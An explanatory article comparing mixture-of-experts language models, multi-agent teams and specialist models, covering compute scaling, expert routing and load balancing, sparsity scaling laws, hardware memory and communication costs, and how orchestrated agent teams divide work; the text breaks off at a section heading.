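# Mixture-of-experts models and agent teams versus standalone specialist models

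## What dense, sparse and specialist systems are

A large language model is a program that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write code or analyse documents. Many of these jobs require specialist skills, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract, and developers provide those skills in three ways. They can build one very large model and run only a small part of it at a time, a design called mixture of experts (MoE). They can have several agents, which are programs built around language models, work on parts of one job. Or they can train a separate model for one field.

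All three designs respond to the same problem. A bigger model contains more knowledge, but every parameter it runs costs money, and most of that knowledge is irrelevant to any one request. Answering a question about Portuguese tax law, for example, doesn't require the protein chemistry stored in the same network.

### Parameters, tokens, training and agents

A parameter is a number, learned from data, that helps determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In *Mixture-of-Experts*, ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) ask whether a model can gain capacity without using all of it for every token.

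Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor 6 covers the forward pass through the network and the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take about 190 years to complete them.

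Most of that work goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training, either with worked examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning) or with rewards for good outputs. Post-training needs much less compute, so a developer who cannot afford a pretraining run can still adapt a base model to radiology or law.

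An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running a search or a piece of code, reading the result and picking the next step. The software around it, its harness, supplies the tools and instructions. An agent's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once.

### Why size buys knowledge

Larger models tend to know more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, down to the research specialties of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in step with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore added roughly the same number of points to accuracy.

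Li argues that a model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the founding year of a student hacking contest, because it cannot work the fact out from anything else. Even if the model can narrow the year to the last five centuries, picking out the right one takes about nine bits, and published estimates of what a parameter can hold run from two to four bits. Better training, by contrast, fits more reasoning and instruction-following into the same number of parameters, and small recent models match large old ones on tests of these skills. Li looked for a similar trend in factual recall across 100 models of known release date and found none. The method's size estimates for a single model can be off by a factor of three either way, but the contrast between facts and skills rests on the whole set.

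### Three places to leave most of a system idle

An MoE model saves computation on each token. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small learned component, the router, scores them and sends each token to the few that score highest. The router chooses separately for every token at each of these layers, so two words in one sentence can take different paths. Training shapes the experts and the router together. After training, the routing rule is fixed, and the router applies it to each token as it arrives. The name "expert" doesn't imply an assigned job or subject. ElKady and colleagues point out that nobody designs a "code expert" or a "reasoning expert" in advance.

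A model of this design has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the active count it uses for one token. Sparsity is the share left unused, S = 1 − active/total. Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is mixture of experts?*, gives 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters for Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that runs two of its eight experts per token, so S is 0.72. The size of each part can be calculated from these counts. If a is the part that every token uses and e is the size of one expert summed over all layers, in billions, then a + 8e = 46.7 and a + 2e = 12.9. Each expert therefore has about 5.6 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.6 billion, most of it the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another.

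Newer models are much sparser. Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes Kimi K3 as running 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%. Kimi's model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or 3.7%. The percentages differ because part of the network runs for every token, so sparsity is 0.98 by expert count and 0.96 by parameter count.

The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on its active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Mixtral needs about as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter dense model, but a machine must still keep all 47 billion of its parameters in memory. Factual knowledge seems to depend more on total parameters. Among the MoE models in Li's sample, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters for 41%, though the two effects are hard to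 separate because models with more total parameters usually have more active ones too. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, report that MoE models have matched dense ones on language tasks with about a tenth as many parameters active per token. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), developers who use sparse models give up convenience more than accuracy, because sparse models are harder to serve.

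In an agent team, several agents work on one task and exchange messages. Each agent gets its own subtask, tools, instructions and reading material, so it doesn't have to process all the text the task involves. Usually an orchestrator, itself an agent, divides the work and can revise the division during the job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that writes a plan, creates sub-agents with their own context windows, reads their results and creates more sub-agents if it finds gaps. A sub-agent looking up one company's directors doesn't need to hold in its context the pages another sub-agent read about a different company. The sub-agents may all be the same model, in which case they specialise only through their instructions, tools and reading material. An agent team doesn't reduce the number of parameters used to compute each token, and it uses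 more tokens in total. Anthropic found that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

With a specialist model, people do the selecting before the first request arrives. A developer picks the field and the training data, and a customer picks the model. Changing what the model is good at takes more training. A model router, a program that sends each request to one of several whole models, can delay the customer's choice until the request comes in, but not the developer's. Specialist models are seldom trained from scratch. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a podcast interview, Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean recommends starting with a good base model and enriching the mix of data for the field in question.

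The table uses round, invented numbers for a company that wants help in ten fields.

| System | Parameters stored | Parameters run per token | Text held in context | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense general model | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion | 200,000 tokens | 1 large |
| One MoE general model | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 200,000 tokens | 1 large |
| Six agents, all using that MoE model | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 1,200,000 tokens, in six windows | 1 large |
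| Ten dense specialists built on one base model | 1,000 billion (100 billion each) | 100 billion | 200,000 tokens | 1 large, 10 small |

By the 6ND rule, with active parameters as N, pretraining the dense general model takes about ten times as much compute as any other system in the table. The MoE model and the ten specialists need nearly the same compute, and each option has 1,000 billion parameters in total. But every specialist needs its own command of language and its own ability to follow instructions. If those take 30 billion parameters, the ten models use 300 billion to store the same abilities ten times. A hospital that wants only one specialist stores just 100 billion parameters, whereas the owner of the MoE model must keep all 1,000 billion loaded to answer a single medical question.

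The row for the team makes its compute use look lower than it is. At Anthropic's ratio of fifteen times the tokens of a chat, and 100 billion parameters per token, a team would use one and a half times the compute of a chat with the dense model. However, that ratio compares typical uses, and people bring harder jobs to teams than to chats.

Real products can combine these kinds of system. Kimi reports that K3, an MoE model, analysed 391 gravitational-wave events with more than twenty sub-agents running at once. A general model can also learn from specialists. Dean recalls in the Latent Space interview that Google researchers once trained about fifty image models, each on data enriched for one group of categories, such as mammals or indoor scenes. Together, the models performed much better, but serving fifty of them was impractical, so the researchers trained a single smaller model to reproduce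 their combined behaviour. This was the origin of distillation, now a standard way of making small models from large ones.

### What "specialised" can mean

People who argue about specialist AI often have different things in mind. One is knowledge, such as a field's drug interactions, case law or part numbers. A model can store these facts in its parameters, which takes up space, or look them up when needed. Dean calls memorising obscure facts that a search would find a poor use of "precious parameter space", but he still wants a model to have some knowledge of the world. He thinks it should have a rough idea of how long bridges are, and can look up the small ones.

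A model that proves theorems or steers a robot arm has learned a procedure. If Li is right that procedures compress and facts do not, a newer general model of the same size should be able to match a specialist's pure skill more easily than its factual knowledge.

Private information, such as a hospital's records or one person's email, is missing from any model trained only on public text, however large the model is. The owner of that information can let a general model read it when needed or train a separate model on it. Dean prefers letting a general model read email but sees a case for training separate models in health care.

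The last sense is style of judgement, meaning how cautious to be, what to flag and when to decline. An emergency ward may want a triage model that raises too many alarms, while a screening programme with few specialists to follow them up may want fewer, though both models could use the same medical facts. Post-training largely sets this behaviour, and it can hide a model's knowledge as well as direct its use. Li notes that a cautious refusal policy can take tens of percentage points off a model's score on facts it could otherwise supply.

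Even when its sense is defined, "specialist" is a relative label. Bengio and colleagues reserve "narrow AI" for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones. They class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks, but it is still a specialist by field.

### One general system or separate models

Specialised ability can be built into one general system or kept in separate models. Dean predicts that general models "will win out over specialized ones in most cases". His main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One year Google tackled the problems with two specialised systems, one that worked in the proof language Lean and another built for geometry. The next year it used a single general model, roughly the one it sells, allowed to reason for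 longer. Mathematics favours his argument, however, because it depends on skill, anyone can check the answers, and no institution holds the relevant facts privately.

*The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view and proposes an ecosystem of specialists that people can combine and swap. The post argues that a general model has to learn the patterns of every field at once, while a specialist can use its whole capacity for one. It acknowledges that scaling has a strong record, and treats Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" as the most serious theoretical objection. This is the observation that general methods that take advantage of more computation have historically beaten methods built around one domain.

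Dean's view is closer to this than his prediction suggests. He says Google cannot put all the robotics data it might obtain, or everything written in 200 more languages, into its general model Gemini, because each addition displaces something else, perhaps skill in a less common programming language. He would like to see modules for health or robotics that work together with a main model. His interviewer, Alessio Fanelli, then asked how much health data it would take to beat a general model that is still improving, and whether that much exists. Dean gave no figure, but suggested that a model trained on a health organisation's non-public records, for its own use, might be better than a general one trained on public data.

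## The case for mixture-of-experts models

Jeff Dean worried that each addition to a single general model displaces something else. A sparse model eases that constraint because its developers can add experts, and with them room for knowledge, without increasing the computation for each token. Between two versions, the developers of A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government programme, raised the number of experts in a layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

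### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward layer then processes each token on its own. In an MoE model, the experts are small feed-forward networks that, together with the router, replace most feed-forward layers.

A token arrives at the router as a vector x, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in Kimi K3) that represents the token and what the model has worked out about its context so far. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row for each expert. Multiplying W by x produces a score s for each expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

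$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The layer picks the k experts with the largest shares (the set T), rescales those shares so that they sum to 1 again, and adds up the experts' outputs f(x) in those proportions:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}\, f_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some token, and k is 2. Softmax converts these scores to shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Only the first two experts run. Their shares sum to 0.83, so the rescaled weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert outputs (2, −1) and the second (0, 4), the layer's output is 0.73 × (2, −1) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (1.46, 0.35). The model adds this to the vector that entered the layer and passes the sum on. At the next MoE layer, a different router with its own matrix scores a different set of experts.

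### Keeping every expert in use

During training, the backward pass updates only the experts that ran. An expert that receives more tokens early on therefore improves faster, and the router learns to score it higher and send it even more tokens. Without a countermeasure, this loop can leave a few experts handling almost all the tokens. The model then holds hundreds of experts in memory but works like a much smaller network. It also trains more slowly, because the other chips have to wait for those with the popular experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), an Amazon study based on about 150 training runs, reports that imbalance also brings sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

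One way to balance the load is to add a penalty to the loss when experts receive unequal numbers of tokens. This works, but training the parameters to even out the load makes predictions somewhat worse. Many newer models instead adjust the choice of experts directly. Their routers use the sigmoid function to give each expert a score between 0 and 1, independent of the other experts' scores, then add a correction called a bias. The k experts with the highest totals run, but the layer weights their outputs by the scores without the bias. After every training step, the training program counts the tokens each expert received and raises the bias of the underused ones.

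For the four experts above, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. If the third expert has been receiving too few tokens and now has a bias of 0.15, its total is 0.77, so it replaces the second. The bias affects only which experts are chosen. The weights are still calculated from the original scores, 0.88 and 0.62, so they are 0.59 and 0.41.

Sarkar and colleagues needed more than this to keep training stable across all their model sizes. They added random noise so that experts near the cut-off are sometimes chosen, but only within a shortlist of high-scoring experts, so that the noise cannot send a token to a wholly unsuitable one. They also rescaled every row of W to a fixed length, because otherwise an expert can receive more tokens just because the numbers in its row are larger.

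Unstable routing looks manageable at scale, though it is a fair objection to the design because dense models need none of these repairs. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's earlier model, describes training a trillion-parameter MoE model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. Its developers credit a change to their optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, so careful routing does not fully explain the result.

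### Shared experts and smaller experts

Every token needs some of the same processing, such as basic grammar. If each token goes to only some of the experts, many experts must learn this processing separately. Designers therefore often add one or two shared experts that run for every token, leaving the routed experts to learn the rest. A.X K2 has one shared expert per layer and K3 has two.

Designers have also moved from a few large experts to many small ones. A layer that runs 2 of 8 experts can combine them in 28 ways. Splitting each expert into four and running 8 of 32 takes the same computation but allows about 10.5 million combinations, so the router can match the combination to the token much more closely.

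K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on the model's text generation, describes a layer that compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and sends it to 16 of 896 routed experts, chosen by sigmoid score plus bias. The paper's dimensions imply that each routed expert in a layer has about 33 million parameters. Over the 92 MoE layers listed on Kimi's model card, the routed experts total 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model. The 16 chosen in each layer account for 49 billion of the 104 billion parameters active for a token, and most of the rest are in attention and the shared experts.

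### From 1991 to trillion-parameter models

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. They trained several small networks together with a gating network that weighted each one for a given input, and tested the system on distinguishing vowel sounds. Every expert still ran on every input, so the design saved no computation. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues, including Hinton and Jeff Dean, placed up to thousands of experts inside a language model and ran only a few per token. The Switch Transformer, published in 2021 by William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer, ran only one expert per token and exceeded a trillion parameters. Mixtral brought the design to a widely used open-weight model in late 2023, and DeepSeekMoE combined small experts with a shared one in 2024. A.X K2 and K3 both follow that pattern.

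Most of the figures below come from the models' makers, but those for DeepSeek's V4 Pro come from a newsletter, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Sparsity here is measured by parameter count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 0.97 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 0.95 |
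| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 0.97 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,780 billion | 104 billion | 0.96 |

### Why sparsity pays

By the 6ND rule, K2's training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens). A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 31 times as much compute to train on the same text. With K2's compute, it could train on only half a trillion tokens, or half a token per parameter, which is far too few to train it well.

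In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how far this advantage goes. They trained language models on a public mix of web pages, code and encyclopaedia text, using from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations of training compute. They varied total size and tried seven levels of sparsity (0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98%), defined as the share of experts, not parameters, that are idle. For each amount of compute, they fitted a smooth surface that predicts loss from size and sparsity, and checked it against models they had left out of the fit.

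At every compute budget, the lowest achievable loss fell as sparsity rose, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Extra total parameters give a model more capacity to fit the text, and fewer active parameters let it train on more text with the same compute.

That result puts no limit on total size. When Abnar and colleagues held total parameters fixed, the best sparsity for a small model was well short of the maximum. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, it was zero at most compute budgets, because a sparse model that small has too few active parameters to process each token well. The best sparsity rose with model size but fell as the compute budget grew, since more compute lets a developer run more of the model on every token. The largest budget in the study was about one three-thousandth of K2's, so the study's exact thresholds may not carry over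 to current models.

A low training loss is useful only if it leads to good performance on tasks. Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. Denser models did better on reading comprehension, and Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparse models do less computation per token. This fits a 2024 study they cite by Jelassi and colleagues, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off below that of dense models with as many total parameters.

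Longer written reasoning may close some of this gap, because each extra token adds computation. Abnar and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. They varied the length of the answers by showing each model ten worked examples rewritten at different lengths. Accuracy rose with length for every model, and the one MoE model gained more per extra word than expected for dense models of similar active size. The evidence is limited to that one MoE model, but current models routinely write long reasoning before they answer, so the weakness on reading tests probably matters less now.

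### A law for the loss

Abnar and colleagues turned their results into a formula, and Sarkar and colleagues added the size of the experts to it in August 2026:

$$L = a/N^{\alpha} + b/D^{\beta} + c/u^{\lambda} + j/(u^{\delta} N^{\gamma} G^{\eta}) + e, \qquad u = 1 - S$$

N is now total parameters, D is training tokens, and u is the share of parameters used for each token. G is the width of the dense feed-forward layer that the experts replace divided by the width of one expert, so a larger G means smaller experts. The other letters are constants that Sarkar and colleagues fitted to runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total parameters.

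The table uses their constants in the formula to show what each term contributes. It compares two models that each have 14.5 billion active parameters, are trained on 1.42 trillion tokens and use experts a quarter of the full width, so their training compute is the same.

| Term | Meaning | S = 0.70, 48 billion total | S = 0.956, 330 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/N^α | loss from limited capacity | 0.64 | 0.53 |
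| b/D^β | loss from limited text | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| c/u^λ | sparsity floor | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| j/(u^δ N^γ G^η) | interaction of sparsity, size and expert width | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| e | constant | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Predicted loss | | 1.44 | 1.39 |

The sparser model has nearly seven times the parameters, which lowers the capacity term by 0.11, but its sparsity floor is 0.06 higher. The floor depends only on the share of the model that runs, so neither more parameters nor more text can reduce it. The sparser model is still better, but by about half as much as the capacity term alone would suggest.

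The interaction term is negligible at this size but matters much more for small models. With a billion parameters and sparsity of 0.95, it adds 0.11 to the loss for full-width experts and 0.03 for experts a quarter as wide. This is the statistical case for many small experts. In the actual training runs, loss fell as experts shrank to a quarter of full width, but levelled off or rose slightly at an eighth.

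The split between terms is less certain than the total. Sarkar and colleagues warn that the data fix most of the constants only in combination, so a different set could fit about as well. Abnar and colleagues even got the opposite sign for λ, which turns the floor into a bonus for sparsity. The Abnar formula explained 99% of the variation among the models used to fit it, but only 68% among the sparsest models, which they held out. Sarkar and colleagues held out the largest models in their sweep and predicted those models' losses to within about 0.008 on average.

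Two other scaling papers from 2026 examine matters that this formula leaves out. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, ask how a developer should divide the compute for each token between experts and attention. They varied the ratio r of expert compute to attention compute while holding the budget fixed, and found a clear best value, which grows as a power of the compute budget C:

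$$r^* = \alpha_r C^{\beta_r}, \qquad \beta_r = 0.24\,(1-S)^{0.21}$$

A tenfold larger budget raises the best ratio by a factor of about 1.6 when half the experts are idle and about 1.3 when 95% are idle. A developer who copies a small model's proportions into a large one therefore gives the experts too small a share, although the error is smaller for very sparse models. Like the Apple study, this one counts only arithmetic, not communication between chips.

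Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, asks what can be proved about sparse models. For a simplified class of them, the paper derives an upper limit on the error after training on n examples. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the limit is

$$\underbrace{N_{\text{act}}^{-2\sigma/d}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{n}}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\frac{L\,\ell\,k\,\log(eM/k)}{n}}_{\text{routing}}$$

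N_act is the active parameter count, σ measures how smooth the pattern in the data is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. The model has L layers, reads passages of ℓ tokens and runs k of M experts. The approximation part shrinks as active parameters increase, and the estimation part grows if there are too few examples to train them. The total parameter count does not appear in the limit. Extra experts affect it only by slightly increasing the routing part, so it does not guarantee any benefit from a large pool of idle experts.

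Experiments in the same paper show how cautious the limit is. Loss rose with the routing factor, k log(eM/k), only while the pool was at most eight times the number of active experts. Beyond that, bigger pools helped. With four active experts, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 raised the factor from 9.5 to 15.1, yet the loss fell from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the gain to specialisation among the experts, which a worst-case proof cannot capture. Current models have pools far more than eight times the number of active experts (56 times in K3), so the experiments are a better guide to them than the limit is.

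### One model for every request

The strongest case for a single sparse general model rests on convenience as well as these savings. The model uses the same language and reasoning skills in every field, whereas separate specialists would each have to learn them.

Many requests also cross fields. A hospital lawyer who asks whether a consent form covers a new use of patients' blood samples needs an answer that combines medical knowledge, legal knowledge and clear drafting. With separate models, someone has to choose one before knowing which knowledge the answer will need. In an MoE model, routers choose the experts, so the user doesn't have to pick a model. This advantage holds whether or not individual experts correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

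A developer can also build new products from a single base model without another pretraining run. In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further post-training (Deutscher, 2026, *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*). It scored 92.7% on BenchCAD, a test of writing code that defines three-dimensional objects, within four points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It beat both on OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of financial analysis. It fell well behind them in cybersecurity, where Moonshot says it removed material from the post-training data to address safety risks. One model can therefore serve several fields, but only those its developer chooses to train it in.

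### Memory and traffic between chips

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory, including the idle ones. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill some seventy chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs tens of terabytes, because the chips must also hold the gradients, the optimiser's state and many intermediate results. Once the model is in use, lower precision reduces the memory it needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot prepared K3 for 4-bit numbers from the fine-tuning stage onward, which would cut the weights to about 1.5 terabytes. The model would still need nearly twenty chips for the weights alone.

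A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can spread the cost of this memory across them, because their combined tokens keep most of the experts in use. A hospital with a few hundred questions a day would leave nearly all of the memory idle nearly all of the time.

Splitting the experts among chips creates traffic between them. If eight chips share K3's experts, each holds 112 of the 896 in a layer, and with 32 chips each holds 28. A token's sixteen experts will usually sit on several chips, so at each of the 92 MoE layers its vector has to be sent to those chips and the results sent back. In tests by Sarkar and colleagues, spreading experts over more chips helped within a single eight-chip server, where the links are fast, but hurt once the traffic had to cross between servers.

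Experts also process tokens in small blocks. If a chip processes four passages of 2,048 tokens and the router picks 2 of 96 experts for each token, each expert receives about 171 tokens at a time. Chips reach their top speed on much larger blocks. According to Sarkar and colleagues, an estimate that treats the experts' work as one large block can overstate the speed by up to a factor of ten.

These overheads change which model is best. If only arithmetic counts, the law predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest model it covers, with S at 0.985. Sarkar and colleagues then estimated how much useful arithmetic each design could do on real hardware, starting with 32 Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. Past a sparsity of 0.96, the chips could not finish the planned computation in time. The best design now fell inside the range of sparsities instead of at the top, and its predicted loss was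 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model under the same time limit. That difference is a little over half the improvement from raising S from 0.70 to 0.956 in the table above.

For 256 chips running for 20 days, the search picked the 330-billion-parameter model in that table. It uses only about 12% of the chips' peak speed. A denser model would complete 58% more arithmetic in the same time but end with a higher loss, so keeping the chips as busy as possible is also the wrong goal. As Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of chips and days, the best sparsity stayed between about 0.915 and 0.963 with no clear trend, while the best active size grew from around 14 billion to 58 billion parameters on the largest cluster.

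They checked the method with four real training runs on 64 chips, and the chips' relative speeds matched the predicted order. The run with the smallest experts and the fewest active parameters was best for much of training when judged by the amount of arithmetic. A larger model with wider experts overtook it much sooner when judged by chip time, because it got about 1.2 times as much useful work from the same hardware. The final margins were small. The predictions for the 256-chip cluster also extrapolate about 150 times beyond the largest run used to derive the law, and better communication software could shift the optimum again.

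Hardware costs weaken the case for sparsity but don't overturn it, since the best models in this analysis still leave more than 90% of their parameters inactive. Commercial models are similarly sparse. The 2025 and 2026 models in the table of open models have sparsities between 0.95 and 0.97, at or just above the top of the range that Sarkar and colleagues found. Moonshot increased active parameters slightly faster than total parameters from K2 to K3, so the larger model is, if anything, slightly less sparse.

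All these calculations assume plenty of fresh text, and Sarkar and colleagues' runs used each token only once. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and MoE models with equal active parameters, from about 82 million to a billion, and finds that the MoE models overfit more to repeated data: they learn the repeated text too closely and do worse on new text. Under the 6ND rule, a sparser model can train on more tokens with the same compute, but the benefit shrinks if the extra tokens are repeats. This matters little for a developer with trillions of tokens of varied web text, but more for one who wants to train a sparse model further on a hospital's notes or a firm's case files, which may be small enough that training has to go over them many times.

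## The case for agent teams

A single copy of an MoE model, however sparse, works through a task one step at a time and has to fit what it needs into one context window. The documents that lawyers review before a company takeover can run to tens of millions of tokens, while the release notes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a model from April 2026, list a window of about 262,000. An agent team works around both limits by splitting the job among many copies of a model, or several different models, running at once.

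### How a team runs

The orchestrator starts with a plan. In Anthropic's research system, it saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan. It then writes a brief for each sub-agent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and a boundary between its subtask and the others. Early versions of the orchestrator wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

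Each sub-agent starts with a context window that holds little more than its brief and a description of its tools. It runs a search, reads the results, judges whether the source is any good and writes a better query. Everything it reads stays in its own window, and when it finishes it sends back only its findings, so the orchestrator may receive one page instead of a hundred.

Once no gaps in the findings require more sub-agents, the orchestrator writes the answer. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent then matches each claim in the report to its source in the documents.

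Compression keeps the orchestrator's context small but loses information. If a sub-agent leaves out a detail that seemed minor, the orchestrator can't tell that the detail existed. Anthropic's orchestrator also waits for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish. Until then, it can't redirect a sub-agent that has misunderstood its brief, the sub-agents can't consult each other, and a single slow search delays the whole system.

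### Four arrangements

Not every team has an orchestrator. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish four arrangements by who sends messages to whom:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives out work and checks the results over several rounds, as in Anthropic's system.
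- In a decentralised team, every agent reads every other agent's answer and revises its own, for a set number of debate rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets sub-agents send each other some messages.

The table gives the number of model calls each design needs, where k is the number of calls one agent makes in a round of work, n the number of agents, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of messages between sub-agents. The formulas describe how the counts grow, so the example sets every constant factor to one. It assumes four agents, ten calls per agent in each round of work, two orchestrator or debate rounds and one round of messages between sub-agents.

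| Arrangement | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | 10 |
| Independent | nk + 1 | 41 |
| Decentralised | dnk + 1 | 81 |
| Centralised | rnk + r | 82 |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | 83 |

These counts understate the differences. When Kim and colleagues ran the arrangements on real tasks, the coordination overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. The hybrid's formula only adds the term p to the centralised one, so messages between sub-agents evidently add far more overhead than that term suggests.

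Large teams usually need an orchestrator, because the number of possible conversations grows with the square of the team's size. A hundred agents that all talk to each other have 4,950 pairs to coordinate, while an orchestrator with a hundred sub-agents has a hundred. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare the choice of whether to use an orchestrator to one engineers face when they spread a program over many computers. A central coordinator lets only one agent at a time change a shared file, but the whole team has to wait if one agent is slow. Without a coordinator, an idle agent can pick up the next job, but two agents may overwrite each other's work.

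### What a team divides

A team whose members all run the same model saves no parameters and, judging by Anthropic's token ratios, uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The team is sparse in the text each agent attends to. If six sub-agents share 600,000 tokens of documents equally, each skips five-sixths of the material, much as a token in Mixtral skips six of the eight experts. This also saves some computation, because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a window of T tokens needs about T²/2 comparisons. One agent reading all 600,000 tokens would need 180 billion, while six agents reading 100,000 each need 30 billion in total. However, the saving applies only to attention, and the briefs, repeated searches and each sub-agent's reasoning add work that can easily outweigh it.

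A team also divides the time a task takes, up to a limit. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much faster a program runs on more processors, gives the speed-up from n agents when a share f of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, ten agents finish it 5.3 times faster and a hundred agents 9.2 times faster. Adding more agents can never make it ten times faster, because the remaining tenth has to run in sequence. If only half the task can run in parallel, the limit is a factor of two.

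Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how much faster teams of one to five agents could finish twenty small programming jobs when each agent got a fixed share. In one version, eighteen of the jobs were independent. In another, ten formed a chain in which each job had to wait for the one before, and in the last, sixteen depended on other jobs. The speed-up shrank as the dependencies grew, to almost nothing in the last version. Even with eighteen independent jobs, the typical speed-up was about 2.2 times, while Amdahl's law allows at most 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit, while teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it.

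Many copies of one model can look up more than a single copy can, but they all recall the same facts. Telling a sub-agent that it is a tax lawyer changes what it looks for and how it writes, but doesn't add facts that are missing from the model's parameters. A team needs different models to divide knowledge. Moonshot's release notes describe an early version of such a team, called Claw Groups, in which users connect agents that run any model and Kimi K2.6 assigns each task to the agent whose skills and tools fit it best. The coordinator's job is similar to that of the router in an MoE layer, except that it chooses between whole models and has to judge their abilities from the outside.

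### Deliberation as a mixture of experts

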